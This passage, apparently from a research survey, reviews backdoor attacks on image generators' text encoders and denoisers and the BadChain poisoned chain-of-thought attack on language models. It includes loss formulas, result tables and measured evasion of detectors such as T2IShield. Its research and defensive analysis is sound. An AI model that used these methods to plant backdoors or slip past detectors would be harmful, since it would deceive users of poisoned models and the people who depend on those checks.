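Newer generators combine several text encoders, so clean encoders that receive the same prompt may counteract a poisoned one. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 in *Tuning Just Enough*. This model uses CLIP-L, the encoder from the early versions, together with the larger CLIP-G and T5-XXL, a language model from Google. T5-XXL holds about 85% of the three encoders' 5.6 billion weights.

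The researchers poisoned each encoder separately with the same two losses, then generated pictures with all seven combinations that included at least one poisoned encoder. They tried four kinds of target:

- **Whole prompt:** a hidden prompt replaces the user's.
- **Object:** one thing replaces another, such as a cat or a banana instead of a dog.
- **Style:** the scene stays the same but becomes, for example, a pencil sketch.
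- **Action:** a person who should be pointing at an animal holds, touches or kisses it.

Image classifiers evaluated the object and style attacks. For the other two attacks, a visual question-answering model checked whether the target was in the image. The table compares the full set of three encoders with the smallest subset that did about as well. The clean generator's FID was 24.46.

| Target | Smallest sufficient set | ASR, smallest set | ASR, all three | FID, smallest set | FID, all three |
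|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 97.8% | 97.8% | 25.99 | 25.99 |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 24.82 | 25.08 |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 24.35 | 25.01 |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% | 24.54 | 25.10 |

Poisoning CLIP-G alone matched poisoning all three encoders, but only on objects, and no other single encoder could do this. For the whole prompt, poisoning a single encoder was not enough, and poisoning both CLIP encoders gave an attack success rate of 70.0%.

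The attacks reduced the quality of clean pictures only slightly. The whole-prompt attack caused the largest increase in FID in the table, about 1.5 points. Differences of a few tenths are hard to interpret, because the paper gives the FID for the two-encoder style attack as 24.35 in one place and 24.72 in another. Scores for how well clean pictures matched their prompts did not consistently decline.

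The whole-prompt attack probably has to backdoor T5-XXL because a clean T5-XXL still encodes the user's scene. The object attack may avoid this obstacle because its trigger is a homoglyph inside the word "dog" itself. The clean encoders receive a misspelling that may no longer mean "dog" to them, which would make it easier for a backdoored CLIP-G to determine what appears. The action attack changes a letter of "pointing" in the same way. Chen and colleagues report no test with the trigger elsewhere in the prompt, so backdooring one CLIP encoder may not be enough when the original word is intact.

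Even with all three encoders poisoned, the action attack failed about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the denoiser partly determines how two figures interact. They report a success rate of zero for the clean generator on every target. This is surprising for actions, since a picture of someone pointing at a dog will sometimes show them touching it.

### Small adapters in place of full training

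Chen and colleagues then froze the encoders' original weights and trained low-rank adapters on the smallest sufficient sets. They call this method MELT.

| Target | Adapter weights | Share of all encoder weights | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 11.40 million | 0.20% | 99% | 25.01 |
| Object | 6.32 million | 0.11% | 99% | 24.78 |
| Style | 8.06 million | 0.14% | 100% | 24.29 |
| Action | 8.06 million | 0.14% | 77% | 24.54 |

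The adapters did as well as full training on every target. The paper gives their size as "fewer than 0.2%" of encoder parameters, which is correct for three targets but slightly too low for the whole prompt, where the share is 0.204%. These percentages also count encoders that the attack doesn't change. The object adapter is 0.91% of the size of CLIP-G, the only encoder it changes.

Extra encoders therefore give a generator little protection. To replace the whole picture, an attacker must poison all three, but can do so by training fewer weights than the 123 million in the single encoder that Struppek and colleagues retrained. However, the victim has to install three poisoned parts instead of one.

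### Editing an encoder without training data

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, insert the backdoor by editing one layer of the encoder, much as BadEdit does in a language model. (They are a different group from the teams behind BadEdit and BackdoorLLM.) They add the product of two vectors, u and v, to the layer's weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + uv^{\top},\qquad W'x = Wx + (v\cdot x)\,u$$

Here x is the layer's input. If v · x is close to zero, the output hardly changes. If the trigger makes v · x large, the edit pushes the output in direction u, which leads to the embedding of the attacker's target. The two-by-two example for BadEdit was such an edit, with u = (3, 0) and v = (0, 1).

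An optimisation that takes about 25 seconds finds the two vectors. It needs no training data, only a few prompt templates that contain the trigger. A layer near the middle of CLIP worked best.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TWIST had an average ASR of 91.00% over four object swaps, such as a cat for a dog. The paper presents this as a 78-point improvement on EvilEdit, which edits the denoiser's cross-attention layers and scored 12.75%. But the older teacher-student method scored 90.35% in the same test, so TWIST's main advantage over it is convenience. EvilEdit's score is in doubt, because Chen and colleagues measured 100% for it on an object swap in the same generator.

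The trigger in these swaps is the ordinary word for the object, so everyone who asks for a dog gets a cat. This barely counts as a backdoor, because a single test prompt would expose it. TWIST also works with hidden triggers, and had an attack success rate of 95.4% when the trigger was an accented letter.

Li and colleagues also tried FLUX.1, a newer generator that combines CLIP-L with T5-XXL. They edited only T5-XXL and tested only the dog-to-cat swap, which succeeded 95% of the time. FID on clean prompts rose by 3.27 points, from 29.48 to 32.75, compared with at most 1.14 points on the four Stable Diffusion versions they tried. The encoder an attacker needs to edit depends on the generator as well as the target. Editing CLIP-G was enough to swap objects in Stable Diffusion 3, while FLUX has no CLIP-G and editing T5-XXL was enough there.

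Users often customise a generator with adapters made by other people, and these adapters could disturb a backdoor. Li and colleagues downloaded ten and tested the dog-to-cat backdoor with each. The ASR averaged 88% with the five adapters unrelated to dogs and 64% with the five made for drawing dogs. Results for the dog adapters ranged from 0% to 97.4%.

### Checking prompts and encoders

Scanning prompts for non-Latin characters is a simple defence against homoglyphs, but Struppek and colleagues expect it to miss other triggers, such as emoji and acronyms. It would also flag every prompt in Russian or Greek, so a more practical filter would look for single words that mix alphabets. No character filter can catch a trigger made of ordinary text. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one such attack, IBA, whose trigger is the structure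 of the sentence.

*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes making small changes to the text of a prompt. This could break a trigger that depends on one exact character. It would help against a trigger that is an ordinary word only if the changes happened to affect that word.

Other defences monitor the generator while it works. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) compares several of them on attacks including Rickrolling and IBA. Some examine the denoiser's attention or its neurons' activity, and one checks how consistent the pictures stay when the prompt changes slightly.

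Li and colleagues argue that TWIST would escape attention-based detection because it doesn't alter the attention layers, but they didn't test this. The argument is weak, because Rickrolling doesn't alter the denoiser's attention layers either, and researchers still use it to test these detectors. The denoiser's cross-attention works on the encoder's output, so a false embedding could leave signs in the cross-attention even when the layers are unaltered.

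A user can also check the encoder before running it. *REDEditing* (2025), which presents an editing attack, suggests watermarks as a temporary measure to reveal tampering with a model's weights. Stable Diffusion normally uses CLIP exactly as its developers released it, so an easier way to detect changes is to compare the encoder file's checksum with that of the official release. This doesn't help people who deliberately download a modified encoder.

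### How a victim would meet the trigger

These attacks depend on people installing text encoders from strangers, and there is some evidence that they do. Li and colleagues report that the three most popular text encoders on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads, though this does not show that any of them was malicious. They also cite Zeng and colleagues (2025), who identified a text classifier on Hugging Face, with more than 33,000 downloads in a month, as very likely to contain a backdoor. That finding relies on a detector and concerns a different kind of model, so it is weak evidence about text encoders.

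A hidden trigger works only if the person who installed the encoder also uses a prompt that contains it. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish prompts online or offer a tool that rewrites prompts. Chen and colleagues call this realistic because users often copy prompts from untrusted sources. Many people share prompts, but neither paper estimates how often a poisoned prompt would reach somebody with the matching encoder. Most people who copied it would have a clean encoder and get a normal picture, or at worst a slightly odd one.

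The second condition is easier to meet when the victim is a company that runs a public image service. If the company installs the poisoned encoder, the attacker can type the trigger themselves as a customer. A harmless-looking prompt could then produce a picture that the service's prompt filter is meant to prevent. The attacker would still have to get past any filter that checks the finished picture.

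If the trigger is an ordinary word, users will type it themselves once the encoder is installed, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything more. Users would notice at once if the encoder swapped dogs for cats, but Li and colleagues also show sample pictures in which a request for a cola produces a Pepsi and a request for shoes produces Nikes. Each picture matches its prompt, so a user would have to generate many pictures, or compare them with a clean generator's, to notice that the brand never changes.

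## Backdoors in the denoiser of an image generator

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the denoiser and leave the text encoder unchanged. Installing a clean encoder will not remove this kind of backdoor.

### Predicting the noise

To train a denoiser, developers add random noise to a picture and have the model predict what they added. Stable Diffusion first compresses the picture into a list of numbers, z. At step t, the noisy version is

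$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where ε is the noise and a_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. Training minimises the average squared error of the prediction:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

Here ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction and c is the encoded prompt. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

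The prompt matters because a noisy picture is ambiguous. Suppose one number in it is 0.2 and a_t is 0.64, so z_t = 0.8z + 0.6ε. The clean value could have been 1 with noise of −1, or −0.5 with noise of 1. The prompt helps the denoiser predict which is more likely. In a backdoored denoiser, the trigger shifts the predicted noise, say from −1 to 1, and removing that noise step by step leads to the attacker's picture.

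### Training the hidden rule

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, trained backdoors of this kind into Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their attack, BadT2I, uses an invisible character as its trigger. The payload is a small fixed image in the corner of the picture, the replacement of one object with another, or a change of style.

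For the corner image, the loss is

$$L=\lambda\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(z^{p}_t,t,c_{tr})-\varepsilon\rVert^2+(1-\lambda)\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\varepsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

averaged over the training data. In the first term, z^p is a picture with the patch pasted on and c_tr is a prompt with the trigger, so the denoiser learns that triggered prompts go with patched pictures. In the second, ε̂ is a frozen clean copy of the denoiser, and the model has to match its predictions on ordinary prompts.

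The other two payloads use the frozen copy as a teacher in the first term as well. To turn dogs into cats, the researchers give both models a noisy picture of a cat. The teacher's caption mentions a cat, while the trained model's caption mentions a dog and contains the trigger. The trained model learns to match the teacher's prediction. This needed only 500 captioned pictures, half of each animal. For styles, the teacher's prompt names the style and the trained model's prompt contains the trigger instead.

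Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each kind of payload to detect whether a picture showed it. The clean model's FID (lower is better) was 12.97.

| Payload | ASR | Change in FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Corner image (three versions) | 88.5% to 98.8% | +0.03 to +0.47 |
| Dog to cat | 65.8% | −0.22 |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | −0.02 |
| Style (three versions) | 60.1% to 75.7% | +0.19 to +0.28 |

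The corner image is probably easiest to learn because it is the same every time, like the fixed refusal message in BackdoorLLM, while a cat has to be drawn to fit each scene. But the object backdoor learned more than a swap of two words. When a triggered prompt mentioned a puppy, the model drew a kitten, although "puppy" never appeared in training.

BadT2I's title describes the attack as data poisoning, but the attacker also controls the training. The attack adds a frozen teacher to the loss, which someone who only contributes pictures and captions can't do. The closest test of that situation was a version of the corner-image attack that mixed in poisoned pairs without the second loss term. It worked, but it reproduced the patch less accurately than the full attack and damaged clean pictures more.

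When the trigger was a phrase made of ordinary words, parts of the phrase were at first enough to make the patch appear. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by adding clean examples that contained only some of the words or had the phrase in the wrong position. Wen and colleagues later needed similar examples for their trigger, which combined length with a word.

The corner-image backdoor survived 10,000 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. It disappeared quickly when the fine-tuning data paired normal pictures with prompts that had the trigger in its usual position, and more slowly when the trigger was in random positions. A defender who finds the trigger can therefore remove the backdoor, but removing it quickly also requires knowing the trigger's usual position.

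### Editing what a phrase means

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor without training data by editing the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the encoded prompt by two matrices. One produces keys, which determine where in the picture each word has an effect, and the other produces values, which determine what the effect is. *EvilEdit* changes these matrices so that the trigger's keys and values match those of another phrase, and the denoiser then draws what that phrase describes.

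Let W be one of these matrices, c_tr the encoded trigger and c_ta the encoded target. EvilEdit looks for the matrix W* that minimises

$$\lVert W^{*}c_{tr}-Wc_{ta}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W^{*}-W\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the trigger produce what the target used to produce, and the second keeps the edit small. For a trigger encoded as a single vector, the solution is

$$W^{*}=W+\frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^{2}}$$

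The edit also affects words that overlap with the trigger, as happens with BadEdit, which edits a language model in much the same way. Any other word x shifts towards the target in proportion to c_tr · x. If all the vectors have length 1 and λ is close to zero, a word with a cosine of 0.6 to the trigger gets 60% of the shift. A trigger such as "beautiful cat" overlaps with both "beautiful" and "cat", so EvilEdit adds a list of protected words whose keys and values must stay the same.

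Wang and colleagues report that one edit takes less than a second on a consumer graphics card, changes 2.2% of the weights and succeeds up to 100% of the time. The success rate was still as high as 90% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning all the weights.

One example turns stop signs into speed-limit signs. Some developers use generated pictures as extra training data, so a backdoored generator could mislead a traffic-sign classifier that the attacker never touched, if nobody checks the pictures first.

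### Looking for uniform attention

An attention map shows which parts of the picture a word affects. In a normal picture of a dog under an umbrella, "dog" and "umbrella" have different maps. *T2IShield* (2024) showed that triggers can make the maps of all the words in a prompt look alike, which it calls the "Assimilation Phenomenon". This probably happens because the words other than the trigger no longer correspond to anything in the picture.

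The simpler of its two detectors, FTT, measures how far the maps are from their average:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i-\bar M\rVert$$

M_i is the map of word i, M̄ is the average map and L is the number of words. The first detector treats a low F as a sign of a trigger. For example, if a picture is divided into two regions and two words have the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1), F is 0.71. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), F falls to 0.07. The second detector, CDA, analyses the statistical distribution of the maps.

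According to *Trigger without Trace* (2025), another detector, UFID, changes the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures stay unusually similar. The same paper reports that altering the text of every prompt to break triggers greatly damages ordinary pictures. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025) introduces NaviT2I, which measures how much each word changes the model's internal activity in the first few denoising steps. Triggers stood out less with BadT2I and EvilEdit than with Rickrolling and one other attack.

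### Changing one part of the denoiser

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a chain of blocks that first shrink the picture and then enlarge it. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *BadBlocks* that an attacker can train a backdoor into a small part of the enlarging stage and freeze everything else. In their comparison, this attack changed 18 million of the generator's 1,066 million weights, whereas BadT2I changed 859 million. The BadBlocks attack also needed about 30% of the graphics memory and 19% of the time that BadT2I did.

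The attack success rate was above 99.8% on three generators. FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell slightly on the other two. Training more blocks did not necessarily strengthen the attack, and training too many could weaken it. At poison rates below 10%, the backdoor still worked, but the model had trouble producing the attacker's picture in high resolution. *STEDiff* also argues that attacks on diffusion models change more than necessary.

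The small change also helps hide the backdoor from T2IShield, which averages the attention maps from all the blocks. The normal maps from the unchanged blocks dilute the abnormal ones. Wu and colleagues tested this with five Rickrolling-style triggers. FTT's detection rate was 94% to 97% for the original attack and 9% to 11% for the version that changes only a few blocks.

This comparison probably overstates the improvement. The original attack had an FID of 26 to 32 in this test, while Struppek and colleagues reported 17.54 for Rickrolling, so Wu and colleagues seem to have used an unusually destructive version. They also tried only one detector, and comparing the weights with the official file would still expose the change.

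### A trigger made of meaning

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a situation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase, such as a certain animal chasing a certain insect in a garden. Any sentence that describes the situation should activate the payload, so a defender can't find the trigger by testing words one at a time.

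Their method, SemBD, adjusts the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit, but it trains them so that the keys and values of several trigger paraphrases match those of the attacker's prompt. Sentences with similar meanings have similar encodings, so the edit also works on wordings not used in training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SemBD succeeded with all 100 new paraphrases that the researchers generated with GPT-5. Its average success rate over five pairs of trigger and payload was 99.94%, and 99.63% on the larger SDXL.

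It is hard to stop this backdoor from responding to only part of the trigger situation, so an ordinary user could set it off by accident. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, incomplete versions of the trigger activated the payload 77.78% of the time without a training penalty for such responses and 3.04% of the time with it, but that test seems to have used fragments like those in the training set. In a second test with new sentences, the payload appeared for 17.8% of prompts that left out the place and 14.5% of those that left out the action. On SDXL, it appeared for 37.8% of prompts that left out the animal. SDXL's encodings of those prompts had an average similarity to the trigger of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for full paraphrases, so the denoiser had little to distinguish them by.

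Chen and colleagues also tested earlier attacks against the same detectors. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged. The first row is for an unmodified model, so every flag in it is a false alarm.

| Attack | ASR | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, FTT | T2IShield, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.76% | 18.65% | 11.41% | 5.39% |
| Rickrolling | 97.56% | 68.60% | 67.50% | 83.67% | 69.85% |
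| BadT2I | 53.60% | 96.00% | 46.50% | 13.60% | 7.40% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 22.19% | 37.00% | 35.20% | 10.80% |
| IBA (sentence structure) | 66.20% | 82.95% | 25.70% | 4.00% | 0.20% |
| SemBD | 100% | 12.00% | 20.05% | 25.80% | 2.00% |
| SemBD, one object in the payload | – | 34.00% | 15.70% | 100% | 98.00% |

NaviT2I, UFID and CDA flagged SemBD about as often as they flagged a clean model, or less often. FTT did somewhat better, although its detection rate ranged from 12.0% to 36.4% across six random seeds of the attack. The detectors also had weaknesses against older attacks. T2IShield rarely detected BadT2I, which changes only part of the picture, and no detector caught 40% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts.

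The last row is the most useful for understanding the evasion. SemBD's payload normally contains several related things, which spreads attention over the picture. When the payload was a single object, T2IShield caught almost every case, even though the trigger was still a situation. The same restriction raised FTT's detection of IBA to 99%. T2IShield therefore seems to miss these attacks mainly because of what the payload looks like, and a detector's score against one payload is a poor guide to its score against another.

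Chen and colleagues report that NaviT2I was 88.3% accurate against Rickrolling on a test set that was half clean and half triggered. But a detector that catches 68.60% of triggered prompts can't score above 84.3% on such a set, even with no false alarms, so the two results must come from different tests, or one is wrong. FTT's accuracy against Rickrolling was only 47.0%, worse than guessing, so its high detection rate probably came with many false alarms.

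SemBD was also hard to remove. Its ASR stayed above 90% through fine-tuning on clean pictures. Pruning half of the weights reduced the ASR to zero, but FID rose from 23.83 to 47.53, which left the generator of little use.

All of SemBD's scores come from its developers, and no other group appears to have published a test of it. There is more independent evidence about the older attacks, because later papers use them for comparison. *BackdoorDM* (2025) is a benchmark for attacks and defences on diffusion models, but it first appeared a year before SemBD.

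### Many backdoors in one model

People often download a generator, modify it and upload it again, so one model could collect backdoors from several attackers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Awakening the Hydra*, with eight attackers modifying Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. Together, they planted 50 to 500 backdoors, each of which turned one object into another when its own trigger was present.

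The table compares models with 50 and 500 backdoors. Human judges decided whether triggered pictures showed the attacker's object and whether clean pictures matched their prompts. The unmodified model scored 100% on clean prompts, with an FID of 18.7.

| Method | ASR, 50 → 500 | Clean pictures correct, 50 → 500 | FID, 50 → 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78.3% → 25.8% | 60.1% → 22.4% | 40.1 → 80.92 |
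| Rickrolling | 74.2% → 62.7% | 91.3% → 80.8% | 21.43 → 22.47 |
| Nightshade, with triggers | 81.8% → 86.7% | 83.2% → 59.1% | 22.13 → 21.57 |
| Hydra | 98.8% → 97.5% | 98.3% → 96.6% | 18.9 → 20.11 |

EvilEdit loses the most quality as backdoors are added. Its formula suggests that this happens because each edit slightly shifts every word that overlaps with its trigger, and hundreds of these shifts add up. Chen and colleagues found no loss of quality with a single EvilEdit backdoor.

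Hydra, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, changes both the text encoder and the denoiser. It searches for rare words that disturb other concepts as little as possible, then trains on examples in which a trigger appears beside the wrong object and should have no effect. The choice of words was essential, because with random triggers Hydra's training still gave an ASR of 92.5%, but only 45.3% of clean pictures were correct.

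Applying five other attacks to an already backdoored model lowered the ASR of Hydra's backdoors from 98.8% to 89.2%, so later attacks do not reliably erase earlier backdoors. Ordinary fine-tuning gradually weakened Hydra's backdoors, but less when it used low-rank adapters.

T2IShield did badly here too, with F1 scores from 8% to 32%. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The newer method from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which follows attention through the denoising steps, scored between 20% and 66%.

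Defenders can't rely much on interference between backdoors. It degrades models that hold dozens of carelessly inserted backdoors, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who inserts only one into a clean model.

### Nightshade and damage without a trigger

Nightshade (Shan et al., 2024) is a data-poisoning method included in the Hydra comparison, though it normally has no secret trigger. It poisons the training images for a chosen concept, so the model gets that concept wrong for every user who asks for it.

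Prompting the model for the concept is therefore enough to reveal the damage, whereas a backdoored model would pass the same test. The Nightshade figures in the table come from prompts with added triggers, so they don't measure how well Nightshade works in its usual form.

EvilEdit can make this distinction less clear, as TWIST's object swaps did. If its trigger is the ordinary phrase "stop sign", the only practical difference from Nightshade is that the attacker edited the model instead of poisoning its data.

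### Why image scores are hard to compare

A language model's fixed refusal either appears or doesn't, but someone has to decide whether a picture shows a cat or looks like a watercolour. If a is the true share of pictures with the payload, a judge that recognises a share s of them and wrongly accepts a share f of the rest will report

$$\text{ASR}=s\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

If the true rate is 70%, a strict judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 gives 66%, and a lenient one with s = 0.95 and f = 0.3 gives 75.5%. The error can also depend on the payload, since telling a bicycle from a motorbike is harder than spotting a fixed patch.

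Researchers measure attack success in very different ways. Zhai and colleagues trained their own classifiers. Wu and colleagues measured how closely each picture resembled the attacker's image, which only makes sense when the payload is one particular image. The Stable Diffusion 3 study used a vision-language model to answer questions about the picture. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the CLIP score for how well the picture matched the text passed a threshold.

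People also checked the results, and their assessments sometimes differed widely from CLIP's. For one older attack, BAGM, with 500 backdoors and prompts from the MS-COCO collection, the share of clean pictures counted as correct was 77.2% in the human check and only 34.2% with CLIP. The human figures also have limits, because only one person looked at each picture and there were 100 pictures per model, which can cover at most a fifth of 500 backdoors.

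EvilEdit scored 12.75% in the TWIST study and 100% in two others. The choice of judge may partly explain the difference, although differences in triggers and settings could matter just as much. BadT2I's own dog-to-cat result was 65.8%, compared with 53.6% when Chen and colleagues ran BadT2I on a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion.

Measurements of picture quality have similar problems. For the same clean generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, these papers report FIDs of 17.98, 18.3 and 24.49. FID depends on how many pictures the researchers generate and which photographs they use for comparison, so a backdoored model's score is useful only when compared with the clean model's score from the same test.

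FID also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. In the Hydra comparison, a model with 50 backdoors from the VillanDiffusion attack had an FID of 20.74, about two points worse than the clean model, but people judged only 35.8% of its clean pictures correct.

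## Poisoned worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt

BadChain adds a false step to some of the worked examples in a prompt. It changes nothing else, unlike the attacks on image generators, which all change part of the model.

The attacker must be able to edit the user's prompt. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) suggest that the user might get the prompt from a malicious prompt-writing service, or that the attacker might intercept it on its way to the model.

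### How the model learns the false step

A worked example consists of a question q, some reasoning steps x₁ to x_M and an answer a. BadChain turns it into

$$(q,\;x_1,\dots,x_M,\;a)\;\longrightarrow\;(q\oplus t,\;x_1,\dots,x_M,\;x^{*},\;\tilde a)$$

where t is the trigger, x* is the false step and ã is the answer that follows from it. The original steps stay as they were, so the reasoning is sound until the last line.

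Suppose the question in one worked example is how many pens are in a box after someone adds two to the three already there. The question also contains the trigger, and the reasoning goes from 3 + 2 = 5 to a further step, 5 × 2.1 = 10.5. Another example has no trigger and ends normally, with 4 + 2 = 6. Through in-context learning, the model learns to add the multiplication step when the trigger is present. If the user then asks about six pens and four more, the model answers 10 when the question has no trigger, but multiplies by 2.1 and answers 21 when it does.

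The false step is essential. Xiang and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one that adds the trigger and changes the answer but leaves the reasoning alone, and the earlier attack never succeeded on more than 18.3% of questions. When they asked GPT-4 what the trigger meant, its responses usually described an extra operation if the examples contained the false step. Without that step, its responses gave the trigger no significant role and pointed out that some answers were inconsistent.

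The clean examples also matter because they show the model when not to apply the rule. As Xiang and colleagues poisoned a larger proportion of the examples, GPT-4's accuracy on questions without the trigger eventually fell to nearly zero. They found that an attacker could choose a suitable proportion to poison by testing only 20 questions.

### Results on models from 2023

Xiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 chat model. All four date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The table shows GPT-4's results when the trigger was a meaningless string of characters.

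| Task | Effect of the false step | Answers with the false step | Exact target answer | Accuracy without trigger, clean → poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Multiplies by 2.1 | 97.0% | 89.0% | 91.2% → 90.9% |
| MATH (competition algebra) | Multiplies by 2.1 | 82.4% | 47.1% | 71.5% → 70.2% |
| ASDiv (school maths) | Multiplies by 2.1 | 95.6% | 87.8% | 91.4% → 90.7% |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | Moves to the next letter | 99.6% | 87.4% | 86.2% → 86.2% |
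| StrategyQA (yes or no) | Reverses the answer | 99.1% | 80.4% | 82.8% → 80.5% |
| Letter (joining last letters) | Reverses the letters | 92.6% | 87.8% | 97.0% → 96.2% |

The poisoned examples barely reduced GPT-4's accuracy on questions without the trigger, but they reduced the accuracy of some other models more. On MATH, GPT-3.5's accuracy without the trigger fell from 59.6% to 42.6%, and LLaMA-2's from 33.6% to 19.3%.

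The trigger's position could also matter. When each poisoned example had the trigger at the end, moving it to the middle of the user's question cut the attack's success rate on GSM8K from 97% to 6%. On CSQA, StrategyQA and Letter, the false step still appeared in at least 91% of answers.

### Why the false step and the target answer differ

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on five LLaMA models. On GSM8K, 82.5% of LLaMA-2-7B's answers contained the false step, but only 8.6% matched the attacker's exact target. For LLaMA-3-70B, the figures were 99.2% and 84.4%.

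The gap arises because the target is 2.1 times the correct answer. A model that makes a mistake earlier in its working and then multiplies by 2.1 follows the attacker's rule but misses the target. If the false step is equally likely to follow correct and incorrect working, the share of answers that match the target exactly should be about the model's normal accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with the false step.

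| Model | Accuracy with clean prompt | Answers with the false step | Expected exact targets | Actual exact targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 34.0% | 81.1% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 47.4% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 51.9% | 96.4% | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 87.8% | 84.4% |

The estimate is close for the strongest model and about twice the actual figure for the weakest. Weak models may also get the multiplication by 2.1 wrong, or the poisoned examples may distract them from the original problem. In both cases the user gets a wrong answer, but an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer can't rely on a weak model. The exact-target score therefore mostly measures how good a model is at maths.

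### What the accuracy column measures

The benchmark also reports that LLaMA-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.5% to 0.9% under BadChain. The results table labels these figures clean accuracy, which suggests that the attack ruined the model's answers even to questions without the trigger, but the appendix doesn't specify whether the questions contained it.

The StrategyQA results show that accuracy was measured on questions containing the trigger. Each question has only two possible answers, and the attacker's target is always the wrong one, so on any set of triggered questions the shares of correct answers and target answers should add up to about 100%. They do for all five models. LLaMA-3-70B, for example, scored 25.4% for accuracy and 74.6% for the target. The two figures would not need to add up to 100% if accuracy had been measured on separate questions without the trigger. In the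 original study, which did measure accuracy that way, GPT-4's two figures add up to about 161%.

The 0.9% is therefore almost certainly accuracy on triggered questions, where a low score means the attack worked. This also means the benchmark does not show whether the poisoned prompts affect answers to questions without the trigger.

This is a particular concern for GSM8K, because Li and colleagues poisoned all eight of its worked examples, so none showed the model when to answer normally. In the original study, GPT-3.5 still scored 69.0% without the trigger when given eight poisoned examples, compared with 72.2% on a clean prompt. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply when a large share of the examples was poisoned. The LLaMA models could have followed either pattern.

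### Are better reasoners more vulnerable?

Both studies conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable to BadChain. The original study's evidence comes from four models. The table averages their results over the six tasks, two kinds of trigger and two ways of prompting.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Answers with the false step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 57.9% | 76.6% |
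| PaLM 2 | 66.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% |

Of the four models, the best reasoner is the most vulnerable and the worst is the least vulnerable, but between the middle two, the weaker reasoner is more vulnerable. The models come from three companies and also differ in many ways besides reasoning ability.

Xiang and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from self-consistency, which usually improves reasoning by having a model answer ten times and taking a majority vote. The attack success rate was equal or higher with self-consistency in 41 of 48 comparisons. However, voting would raise a high success rate even if reasoning played no part. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of reaching the attacker's target, at least six of the ten would do so about 97% of the time.

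BackdoorLLM provides a better test because it compares several sizes of the same model family. Exact-target scores can't settle the question because being better at maths raises a model's score, so the table below gives the share of answers that contain the false step.

| Model | MATH | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter | Average, including GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 39.0% | 0.9% | 21.9% | 95.0% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
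| LLaMA-2-13B | 15.9% | 10.3% | 88.7% | 77.3% | 26.2% | 49.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 45.4% | 33.1% | 12.9% | 57.3% | 8.8% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 27.0% | 5.0% | 68.6% | 83.8% | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 38.9% | 22.9% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 22.7% | 63.2% |

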